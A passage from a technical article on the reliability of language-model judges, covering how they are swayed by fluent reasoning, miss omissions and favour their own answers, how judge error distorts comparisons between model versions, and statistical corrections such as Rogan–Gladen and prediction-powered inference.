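Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter instead. On Natural Questions, it passed 29 wrong answers when it saw the reasoning, down from 110 without it. It also rejected 51 of the 116 correct answers, up from 11. Tu and colleagues take its higher agreement as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning well. But when most answers are wrong, a judge can raise its agreement by rejecting more answers, and Claude's J went down. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a better example of a judge using reasoning well, because its agreement rose from 63% to 76% and its J from 0.46 to 0.52.

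Some of Claude's 51 rejections may have been reasonable. The key covers only the answers, so a correct answer with bad reasoning counts as correct, but an evaluator grading reasons would want the judge to reject such an answer. Judges also had instructions to pass an answer only if they were sure, so a rejection could mean that the judge was unsure.

Strong judges did much worse when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions correctly. Without seeing DeepSeek's reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 12% of the wrong answers and GPT-4o passed 17%. With the reasoning, they passed 63% and 87%. The wrong answers were the same each time, so the reasoning must have caused the increase. This is worrying for anyone who grades a new model with an older judge.

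Tu and colleagues also tried to separate fluency from truth. They added four true but irrelevant sentences, including one on how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The share of answers that GPT-4o passed fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although 44.8% of the answers in this sample were right. When all four sentences were false, GPT-4o passed slightly more, 23.4%. Adding the sentences affected its grading more than whether they were true. GPT-4o may have treated the odd opening as a sign that Qwen3-8B had malfunctioned.

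The judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025 and had to give a verdict without reasoning first. Newer judges that can think before answering may resist false reasoning better.

The coherence of a judge's own explanation is also a poor guide to whether its verdict is correct. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* read a sample of judges' explanations, about half of which came with wrong verdicts. They flagged only 1.8% of the explanations for contradicting their own conclusion, so checking for contradictions would have caught very few of the wrong verdicts.

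### Generic reasons

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges on pairs of answers with a known difference. GPT-4o expanded a correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a second version with one planted error. There were four kinds:

- an invented fact,
- a reversed logical relationship,
- a cautious claim turned into an absolute one,
- a missing condition or exception.

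Each judge picked the answer it considered better and explained its choice in two to four sentences. When the choice was correct, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the explanation and gave credit only if it identified the planted error. Suppose the flawed answer recommends a drug but leaves out a warning for pregnant patients. "Answer A is more accurate and complete" would earn no credit, nor would an explanation that named a different fault.

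Under this rule, 622 of 700 sampled explanations (89%) passed. Results varied more on the hard subset, the 245 pairs that at least one judge got wrong. There, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations passed, compared with 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, which is probably four out of nine. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 50% to 100% for Pro and from 11% to 78% for Flash, so the true difference between the models may be much smaller, or zero.

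These figures also measure whether judges give specific reasons for their own choices. A judge that does this well might still accept a vague reason, such as "handles strings unsafely", from another model.

Enforcing the rule can make the judge too strict. A person reviewed 120 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's checks and disagreed with ten, all of them rejections of explanations the person found acceptable. Six of the ten concerned omissions. The person could see Claude's verdicts while reviewing, so the true disagreement rate may be higher.

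### Omissions

Omissions are harder for a judge to catch than false statements because the judge has to know what should have been there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on the hard subset, 89.7%, but chose the right answer in only 59.2% of the pairs with an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

Li and colleagues built a second hard set without using the judges' mistakes to select the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again had the highest overall accuracy, 76.3%, but scored 36.7% on omissions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini did best on omissions, with 56.7% and 51.7%, although they were among the weakest judges overall. Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy doesn't predict sensitivity to omissions. That is true of these results, but there were only 30 omission pairs and none of the seven judges did clearly better than chance on them, so the two highest scorers may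 have been guessing.

The second set may also exaggerate the weakness. To make the pairs harder, Li and colleagues had a model add a small flaw to the better answer and one or two true statements to the worse one. A judge could notice the omission in the worse answer and still think the added statements made up for it.

Medical records show the same pattern without that complication. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on AI-written clinical notes, each paired with a clean version. Scores were 0.79 to 0.94 when a note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. A coin flip would score 0.50. The best design asked about completeness as well as accuracy, used a numerical score and combined eight runs, but it still scored only 0.68 on critical omissions. It did worst, at 0.53, when the missing fact still appeared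 elsewhere in the note in other words, an omission a reader might reasonably consider harmless.

Newer judges, too, can fail to notice that stated reasons are incomplete. All three judges in Arunkumar's November 2026 test did so when asked only whether the reasons were correct.

### When the decision is right

A correct decision can make bad reasons look better than they are. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives an example in which two explanations both correctly prefer response A. Response B's answer, "about 5 minutes", is wrong because of a conversion error. One explanation cites this error as the main reason to prefer A. The other calls "about 5 minutes" correct and bases the preference largely on A's presentation. Both score almost perfectly on whether the reasons support the decision, because both give reasons for choosing A. Only separate scores for soundness and coverage show the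 difference.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to answer questions correctly but give wrong explanations, without hinting that the explanations were wrong. In a separate call, they then asked the model that wrote each response whether its answer was right but its reasoning incorrect or misleading. The models answered yes 79% of the time on average. GPT-4o always did, while GPT-5 did so only 47% of the time.

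GPT-5 may have excused bad reasoning, but it may instead have failed to write a wrong explanation in the first place, or decided in the second call that the answer itself was wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig mainly checked whether outputs followed the required format, so the 47% mixes a model's errors as a writer with its errors as a judge. To separate the two, another person or model could write the flawed explanations, and an expert could confirm the flaws.

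In a similar test with incomplete explanations, the models recognised the gap only 46% of the time. But the prompt for writing those explanations includes a faulty example. It asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and gives "11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3" as an incomplete reason. This reason is sufficient, because every non-prime number between 4 and 24 is divisible by 2 or 3. A judge that called it complete would be right, but the test would mark it wrong. The models saw this example each time they wrote an incomplete explanation, so some of their other "incomplete" explanations may also have been complete.

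### Three failed exam papers

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write a legal judgment under the conditions of the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The exam's official committee of experts marked the papers, including their reasoning, and so did GPT-4o, which received the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

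| | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, total out of 100 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, total out of 100 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model), total out of 100 | 8 | 85 |
| Use of legal provisions, each paper, out of 30 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee found that the papers misapplied provisions, cited some that don't exist or merely repeated those in the exam question. GPT-4o gave all three papers nearly full marks on the same criterion. Its marks for language were much closer to the committee's. The committee gave 7 points out of 10 to both GPT-4.1 and Claude, and GPT-4o gave each of them 8.

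Fluency probably explains some of GPT-4o's high marks. The committee remarked that GPT-4.1's paper "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". But fluency can't explain all of them, because Bielik's paper was hard to follow and still received 85 points. Correct outcomes can't explain them all either, because although Claude's ruling was largely right, Bielik had misidentified the main legal issue. GPT-4o seems to have given high marks to anything that resembled a judgment.

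Three papers on one case are too few to estimate how much a judge usually inflates marks, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the gaps of 51 to 77 points are too large to attribute to ordinary differences between examiners. The study also shows that a judge can miss serious errors even when it has the right analysis.

### Which remedies help?

**Supplying a reference** helps most when it is short and specific. In the vulnerability study by Lu and colleagues, the judge compared one root cause with another, and experts overturned a small share of its verdicts. In the simulation study by Berman and colleagues, the judge checked whether explanations had found known defects, and an expert almost always agreed with it. The Polish judge applied broad criteria to a whole legal document, such as whether it used "existing, necessary and applicable laws".

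Breaking the reference into separate points would probably have helped. For example, one question could be whether the paper correctly applies Article 107(3), which restricts bidders from adding documents later. Separate questions also make omissions easier to catch, provided the reference includes the missing point, because judges are better at checking whether an explanation contains a particular point than at noticing that something is missing.

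**Hiding the decision** prevents the judge from giving credit for it directly. This is easy when the model gives its decision and reasons in separate fields, since ordinary code can grade the decision and the judge needs only the reasons. But the reasons often reveal the decision anyway. For example, "This copy runs past the end of the buffer" clearly comes from a report that calls the code vulnerable. A judge that can't see the decision also can't check whether the reasons support it, so that check needs a second call.

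*GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, instructs the judge to work through the statute and, for applied questions, reach its own outcome before reading the answer's conclusion. But if the whole answer is already in the prompt, the conclusion may still influence the judge despite this instruction. Withholding the conclusion until a second call would be safer. A judge that reaches the wrong outcome may also mark down a correct answer.

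The *GRACE* judge must also name a specific defect whenever it gives less than full marks. This discourages vague criticism, but it makes full marks the easy choice, and the judge can't deduct points for an omission it misses. Evaluators could balance this by having the judge quote the passage that earns each point.

**Asking narrower questions** has the best direct evidence. Two of Arunkumar's three judges became much better at spotting unhelpful explanations when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, but the third improved only a little. The question also has to be narrow enough. The best-designed clinical judge was asked about completeness and still missed many omissions.

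Asking the judge more questions also gives it more chances to err. If an explanation must pass five checks and the judge wrongly fails 5% of good explanations on each, independently, it will reject about 23% of good explanations. Reporting each check separately keeps these errors from adding up in a single verdict and shows which kind of mistake the graded model tends to make.

An evaluator can test any of these remedies by taking explanations that experts have passed and planting one error in each. The error can be a false step, a missing essential condition, or a generic reason in place of the specific one. To test whether the decision influences the judge, the evaluator can show it the same bad explanation with a right decision and with a wrong one. The results give a separate error rate for each fault, but they depend on who writes the errors. When Li and colleagues had Claude rather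 than GPT-4o plant the errors, judges' scores fell by up to 40 points, even though the errors were rated equally subtle.

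## How judge error distorts comparisons between model versions

Evaluators usually grade a model to find out whether a new version is better than the old one. A judge that makes mistakes gives both versions slightly wrong scores. The comparison can still be correct if both scores are wrong in the same way, but otherwise the worse version can score higher.

### From a true score to a measured one

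A judge passes the correct outputs it recognises and the incorrect ones whose faults it misses. Suppose a model version produces 1,000 outputs, 600 of them correct. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% passes 540 of the correct outputs and 80 of the 400 incorrect ones. The measured score is 62%, although the true score is 60%.

If *θ* is the true score, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the earlier formula for the expected measured score *p* simplifies to

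*p* = (1 − Sp) + J × *θ*

J is Youden's J, here 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the next version has a true score of 70%, the judge passes 630 of its 700 correct outputs and 60 of its 300 incorrect ones, for a measured score of 69%. The term (1 − Sp) is the same for both versions and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so a real improvement of ten points is measured as 0.7 × 10, or seven points.

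This distortion is fairly mild. As long as J is above zero, the better version still gets the higher score on average. But the measured gap is smaller and therefore harder to detect. With a J of 0.7, an evaluator needs about twice as many outputs (1/0.7² ≈ 2) to be as sure of the gap as with an error-free judge.

### A real drop that looks like an improvement

Suppose instead that the old version has a true score of 70% and the new one 66%. The new version writes more persuasive reasons, so the judge catches only 60% of its incorrect outputs, compared with 80% for the old version. Sensitivity stays at 90% for both.

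| Out of 1,000 outputs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 660 |
| Correct, and the judge passes them | 630 | 594 |
| Incorrect | 300 | 340 |
| Incorrect, but the judge passes them | 60 | 136 |
| **True score** | **70%** | **66%** |
| **Measured score** | **69%** | **73%** |

The new version is four points worse and looks four points better. With 1 for the old version and 2 for the new one, the measured change is

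*p*₂ − *p*₁ = J₁(*θ*₂ − *θ*₁) + (Se₂ − Se₁)*θ*₂ + (Sp₁ − Sp₂)(1 − *θ*₂)

The term with J₁ is the true change after shrinkage, 0.7 × −4 = −2.8 points. The other terms come entirely from the change in the judge's error rates. The sensitivity term is zero and the specificity term is 0.2 × 34% = 6.8 points, so the total is +4.0 points.

A much smaller fall in the judge's specificity, from 80% to about 72%, would hide the drop and make the two versions appear equally good. Unequal error can also create an apparent difference between equally good versions. If both had a true score of 60%, a fall in specificity from 80% to 62.5% would produce an apparent seven-point gain, the same as the genuine improvement in the earlier example.

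Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, uses a simpler calculation that subtracts the outputs the judge wrongly fails from those it wrongly passes for each version. In the table, this gives 60 − 70 = −10 for the old version and 136 − 66 = +70 for the new one. The difference of 80 in 1,000, or eight points, equals the gap between the true change of −4 and the measured change of +4. Epidemiologists have known about this problem since the 1950s, because a medical test can be less accurate in one group of patients than in another.

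The judge's overall accuracy would do little to reveal this distortion. In the example, the judge correctly grades 87% of the old version's outputs and 80% of the new version's. An evaluator who pooled the two sets would report 83% accuracy and an F1 of 88%, and might well consider the judge good enough.

A larger test makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 1,000 outputs per version, the 95% confidence interval for the measured change runs from about 0 to 8 points. With 10,000, it runs from 2.7 to 5.3. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) criticizes public leaderboards on these grounds, because they tend to respond to unstable rankings by collecting more comparisons.

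### "The judge is the same for both, so its errors cancel"

Many evaluators accept that their judge is imperfect but trust it for comparisons, because any error should affect both versions alike. This argument needs three things to be true:

1. The same judge graded both versions, with the same prompt, references and software.
2. A judge that stays the same makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions' outputs.
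3. Mistakes made at the same rates cancel out.

Evaluators can use the same judge for both model versions, although they don't always do so. Even if the judge's error rates are equal for both versions, its errors only partly cancel in the comparison. The measured change has the right direction but is too small, so a true gain of ten points might be reported as seven.

Using the same judge for two model versions doesn't guarantee equal error rates. An examiner who favors neat handwriting will give more undeserved marks to a neat class than to a messy one, even if the examiner grades both the same way.

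The effect can be large. In the study by Tu and colleagues, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shown the models' reasoning, it rejected 92% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-8B but only 37% of those from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. This fall in specificity is much bigger than the one in the example above. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) likewise found that one judge had a J of 0.18 on one model's biology answers and 0.53 on another's.

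Formatting can also distort a comparison. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the markdown answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. If a new model version differed from the old one only in using more bullet points, those four judges would probably prefer it.

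The direction of such a bias also depends on the judge. In Soumik's test, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to prefer the longer of two answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. An update that made answers longer could therefore raise a model's score with one judge and lower it with another. However, Soumik's judges chose between two answers, and a judge that compares one explanation with a specific reference has less scope to apply its own preferences.

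Crayton's data compare prompts rather than model versions, but they show how an overall figure can hide uneven errors. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer that combined rules with a language model flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them. The scorer's F1 was 0.92 across all six prompts, but it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable answers under one prompt and only 1 of 38 under another. With so few answers, a statistical test could not rule out equal error rates. The reference verdicts also came from another language model, so these errors are, strictly speaking, disagreements between two models.

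A judge probably errs at similar rates on two versions of a model that write in the same style and make similar mistakes. But a new version often writes differently, and evaluators can calculate how much that might change its score. If 30% of a version's outputs are incorrect and 70% are correct, every ten-point fall in the judge's specificity adds three points to the version's score, and every ten-point rise in the judge's sensitivity adds seven.

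### Preference or quality?

A judge may favour answers that resemble its own. This bias is hard to measure, because a strong model that often picks its own answers may do so because they are better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. Across all eight judges, Claude Opus 5's answers came first in 69% of the rankings, far more often than any other model's, so extreme self-preference may not be why it ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time.

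To separate preference from quality, Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the self-preference is two places. By this measure, all eight models favoured their own answers:

| Judge | Ranks its own answer above a competitor's | Self-preference, in places |
|---|---|---|
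| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |
| Average of all eight | | 1.22 |

Qwen3.8-27B shows the opposite problem from Claude Opus 5. In lists of eight answers, it usually ranked its own below those of other models, so its win rate suggests no bias toward itself. But it still placed its answers slightly higher than the other judges did.

Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. So the judges were probably responding to a familiar style or familiar ideas about what makes a good answer, rather than deliberately favoring their own model. Removing the scoring criteria also made hardly any difference.

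The judges disagree about the same answers, and these results don't show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol may overrate its own answers, or the other seven judges may underrate them. The doctors who were to check the rankings had not finished their review when the study appeared.

The preference extends to related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared four families of open-weight models, and no judge graded its own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with a tie counting as half a win:

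| Family of the answer | Judge from the same family | Judges from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points (before rounding) |

The Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased toward their own families when the answers are held fixed. Comparing how each judge treats its own family's answers with how it treats the others is misleading here, because the answers differ in quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 points more than other answers, and the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi. But every judge rated Qwen's answers highly, and Yi's answers were the weakest.

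Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against people's verdicts on which answer was better, and the family preference stayed just as strong. They suggest familiarity may explain part of it. On average, the judges gave each token from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused it. The judges were 2024 models and were inconsistent, choosing a different winner in 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. The exact figures may therefore not apply to current models.

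Newer and stronger judges aren't necessarily fairer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, where a fair judge should have little reason to favor its own answer. More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time cut the bias by 31.5% on average. However, two other language models decided which answers were equally good, so any bias they share could affect the results.

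A judge from the same family as two versions of a model may favour both about equally, so most of the bias cancels when their scores are compared. It doesn't cancel when the model is compared with one from another company. The bias could also grow between versions if the developer trained the new one on text from the judge's family, because its answers would then be more similar to the judge's own.

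### Five judges, three winners

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench and then grade all the answers from 1 to 10. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won with Llama as the judge, GPT-5.2 won with itself as the judge, and Gemini 3 Flash won or tied with the other three. The scores of two of the models show what happened:

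| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |

The judges differ widely in how generous they are, but that alone doesn't distort the comparison, since a generous judge raises both scores. In the last row, however, four judges put Gemini slightly ahead, while GPT-5.2 put itself ahead by more than twice as much. Without human grades we can't be sure that GPT-5.2 is wrong, but an evaluator who used only that judge would reach the opposite conclusion from one who used any of the other four.

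Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first in its own ranking but came last in the average ranking, which Zhu and colleagues see as consistent with self-preference. It gave all five models scores between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may also have been unable to tell them apart.

Zhu and colleagues propose having the judges on a panel take turns, with one grading the first answer, another grading the second, and so on, so the total number of judgments stays the same. In simulations with five judgments per question, a single judge chosen at random ranked a different model first than the full panel did 51% of the time. Taking turns reduced this to 20%. When comparing two versions, it makes sense to have the same judge grade both answers to each question, so that a strict judge never grades one version's answer while a lenient one grades the other's.

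Rotation works because each judge's peculiarities average out across the panel. But a bias that all the judges share stays in the score, and a panel can also favour one competitor. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge related to one of the two competitors gave a different result from their balanced reference panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

### When the judge changes between versions

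When two evaluations are months apart, the evaluator may have switched to a newer judge in between. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that the score can then change even if the graded answers are identical.

Switching to a more accurate judge between versions can lower the measured score even when the model has improved. Suppose the old version has a true score of 60%, which the judge from the first example measures as 62%. The new version has a true score of 62%, and its judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. Its measured score is 0.95 × 62% + 0.05 × 38%, or about 61%. The published score therefore falls by about one point, although the model improved by two.

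Evaluators can't assume that a newer or larger judge is better. Yang, Hou and Yang compared Qwen3 judges of four sizes. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between the smallest model and the next one up, but neither of the next two increases in size gave a clear gain on any of the four test sets. Four successive releases from the company MiniMax didn't differ clearly from each other either. Evaluators therefore need to check any new judge against human grades, preferably on the same cases they used for the old one.

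The software that reads the judge's verdicts can also distort scores. In one experiment, two judges debated before giving a final verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But whenever the program could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded "A". It did not save the original replies, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the debate and how much from unreadable replies. Similarly, if a program that grades reasons treats every unreadable verdict as a MISMATCH, a new judge with untidier formatting would lower every model's score.

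Changes to the prompt or the references have similar effects. In the Article 6 example, adding a second lawyer's reason to the reference would raise the score of any model that gives that reason, even though the model hasn't changed.

The remedy is to store every output and, when anything about the grading changes, grade the old and new versions' outputs with the same judge, prompt, references and software. Grading the old outputs with both the old and new judges also shows how much of the change in score comes from the judge. Regrading usually takes little compute, because the evaluated models don't have to answer again.

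Freezing a judge can be difficult because a company may update or withdraw a model that outsiders can use only through its servers. A judge with downloadable weights is therefore safer for long-running comparisons. A frozen judge also stays the same while the models it grades get better at writing convincing reasons. Even if rescoring ensures that one judge grades both versions, that judge may still be more accurate on one than the other.

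### Comparing the versions case by case

If both versions answer the same cases, the evaluator can compare them one case at a time. Suppose the judge grades 500 cases with these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 285 | 25 |
| **Old version fails** | 60 | 130 |

The old version passes 310 cases (62%) and the new one 345 (69%). In 415 cases the result is the same for both versions, so the whole difference comes from the other 85. If *b* cases get worse, *c* get better and there are *n* in total, then

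difference = (*c* − *b*)/*n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here the difference is seven points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 10.6. If the evaluator treated the paired results as two separate samples, the interval would be 1.1 to 12.9. An unpaired test would need about 2.7 times as many cases to be as precise. Pairing helps because some cases are hard for every model, and comparing the versions on the same cases removes that source of variation.

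McNemar's test uses the same 85 cases. If the versions were equally good by the judge's standards, each changed case would be as likely to improve as to worsen. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 25 would then occur by chance well under once in a thousand tries.

Pairing makes the measured difference more precise but not more accurate. If the judge has accepted persuasive but wrong reasons from the new version, many of those cases will be among the 60.

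People could start by reading the 85 cases where the verdict changed, which takes much less time than reading all 500, but they also need to read a sample of the others. If the judge passed the old version by mistake and passes the new version correctly, the new version has improved on that case, but people who read only the changed cases would miss it.

Crayton used a paired check of this kind. For 300 combinations of model and question, the scorer and a reference model both graded the answers to a neutral prompt and to one that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points in the scorer's grades and by 2.3 points in the reference model's, where the confidence interval included zero. The scorer therefore overstated the change by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction under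 the reference model's grades. An evaluator of model versions could use people as the reference and have them grade both versions' outputs on the same cases.

### Why differences in reason match are noisier

Reason match is usually measured on fewer cases than the decision score. Suppose 250 of the 500 cases contain a fault, and the old version detects 150 of them while the new one detects 175. The evaluator grades reasons only for those detections and finds match rates of 60% and 65%. The 95% confidence interval for the five-point difference runs from about −6 to +16 points, so the reasons may have improved a lot or become worse.

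Pairing helps less when comparing reasons, because they can be compared case by case only where both versions detected the fault. That might leave 130 cases, probably the easier ones. Each version's overall match rate also includes faults that only it detected, so the two rates cover different sets of faults. The joint rate avoids this problem by counting every faulty case, detected or not.

Judge error also shrinks differences in reason match, but not differences in decisions that ordinary code has graded. With a J of 0.7 for both versions, a true five-point gain in reason match shrinks to 3.5 points. When match rates are near 60%, distinguishing a five-point gap from chance takes about 740 correct detections per version, while a 3.5-point gap takes about 1,500.

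## Correcting scores for judge error

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can estimate the true score from the measured one. Measuring those error rates requires human grades, so every correction needs a calibration set. The two main corrections use the human grades differently.

### Two corrections, one example

Suppose a model version produces 2,200 outputs. Experts grade a random 200 of them, and the judge grades them all. The 200 calibration outputs come out like this:

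| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Experts fail | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The judge's sensitivity (Se) is 108/120, or 90%, and its specificity (Sp) is 64/80, or 80%, so J is 0.7. The judge passes 62% of the calibration outputs and 65% of the other 2,000.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the older correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The Rogan–Gladen estimator solves the measured-rate formula for the true score:

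*θ̂* = (*p̂* + Sp − 1) / J

Here it gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1)/0.7, or 64%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the experts' grades and uses the judge to make them more precise:

*θ̂* = *h* + *λ*(*p̂* − *c*)

Here *h* is the share of calibration outputs that the experts pass, *c* is the share of the same outputs that the judge passes, and *λ* is a weight. In the original method *λ* is 1, which gives 0.60 + (0.65 − 0.62), or 63%. The judge passes three percentage points more outside the calibration set than inside it, so the experts probably graded a slightly weak sample. The judge's leniency doesn't matter, because it raises *p̂* and *c* equally on average.

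A refined version, PPI++, chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. With *n* outputs graded only by the judge and *m* calibration outputs, that weight is

*λ* = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × *θ*(1 − *θ*)J / (*p*(1 − *p*))

or about 0.65 in the example. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is the same formula with a weight of 1/J, provided that all the inputs come from one calibration set. The methods therefore differ only in how seriously they take the three-point gap:

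| Method | Weight *λ* | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | – | 65% | ±2.1 points |
| Experts alone | 0 | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 64% | ±7.3 points |
| PPI | 1 | 63% | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ | 0.65 | 62% | ±5.0 points |

The judge's own margin of error is the smallest, but it includes only the random variation from which outputs the judge graded and leaves out the judge's bias. The Rogan–Gladen margin is slightly wider than the margin from the experts alone, so in this example the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge than to correct its scores with that method.

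### When J is close to 0

The Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by J, so a poor judge makes it unstable. For example, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 55% has a J of 0.1. If the true score is 60%, this judge passes 51% of outputs on average. If it passes 53% by chance, the extra two points raise the estimate by 20 points, to (0.53 + 0.55 − 1)/0.1, or 80%.

The evaluator doesn't know J exactly either. With 120 correct and 80 incorrect calibration outputs, the 95% interval for this judge's J runs from about −0.04 to 0.24. The interval includes 0, where the formula is undefined, and negative values, where the correction would reverse the ranking of two models.

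PPI++ is much less affected. Its weight for this judge is about 0.09, so the same two points move the estimate by only 0.2. As J approaches 0, so does the weight, and the estimate approaches the one based on the experts' grades alone.

### How many human grades?

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator and give it a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test set and the calibration set. If the calibration set has *m*₁ outputs that people passed and *m*₀ that they failed, the variance of the estimate is approximately

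[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + (1 − *θ̂*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *θ̂*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / J²

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance to either side. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, so that a judge that makes no errors on a small calibration set isn't treated as perfect. They also shift the interval's centre slightly and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

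Adding judge verdicts reduces only the *n* term. In the example above, an unlimited number would reduce the Rogan–Gladen margin from 7.3 points to 6.7. The remaining uncertainty comes from the human grades.

Lee and colleagues work through an example in which a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 30% of a very large test set. They report that an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 calibration cases, half of them correct. This example is unusually favourable. A judge with 70% specificity would pass 30% of outputs if all of them were wrong, so the corrected score is 0 and the half of the interval below 0 is cut off. Their printed formula also seems to require about 360 cases rather than 200. If the same judge passed 70% of outputs, an interval of that width would need about 550.

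The split between correct and incorrect outputs also matters. Lee and colleagues show that for a fairly accurate judge the interval is shortest when

*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p̂* − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

They suggest labelling ten outputs of each kind, roughly estimating the error rates, and using this ratio to divide the remaining budget. For the judge that passes 70% of outputs, the ratio would divide 200 calibration cases into about 115 correct and 85 incorrect ones.

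Evaluators don't know which outputs are incorrect until a person has graded them. If a model is right 90% of the time, they need about 850 human grades to find 85 incorrect outputs, and with that many grades they have little need for a judge.

To see whether a judge helps at all, Lee and colleagues compare the Rogan–Gladen estimate with one that uses the same number of human grades and no judge. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both are above about 85%. If both are 90%, it helps when the true score is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

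*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with eight models that judged one another's answers. Calibrating the judge saved human grades in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human grades as checking the answers directly. These figures leave out the work of finding incorrect answers, so the real savings would be smaller. However, the judges had no answer key, and a judge with a good reference should make fewer errors.

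Both comparisons concern only the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With enough calibration data to set the judge's weight well, PPI++ can't do worse than the human grades alone, because that weight can be 0.

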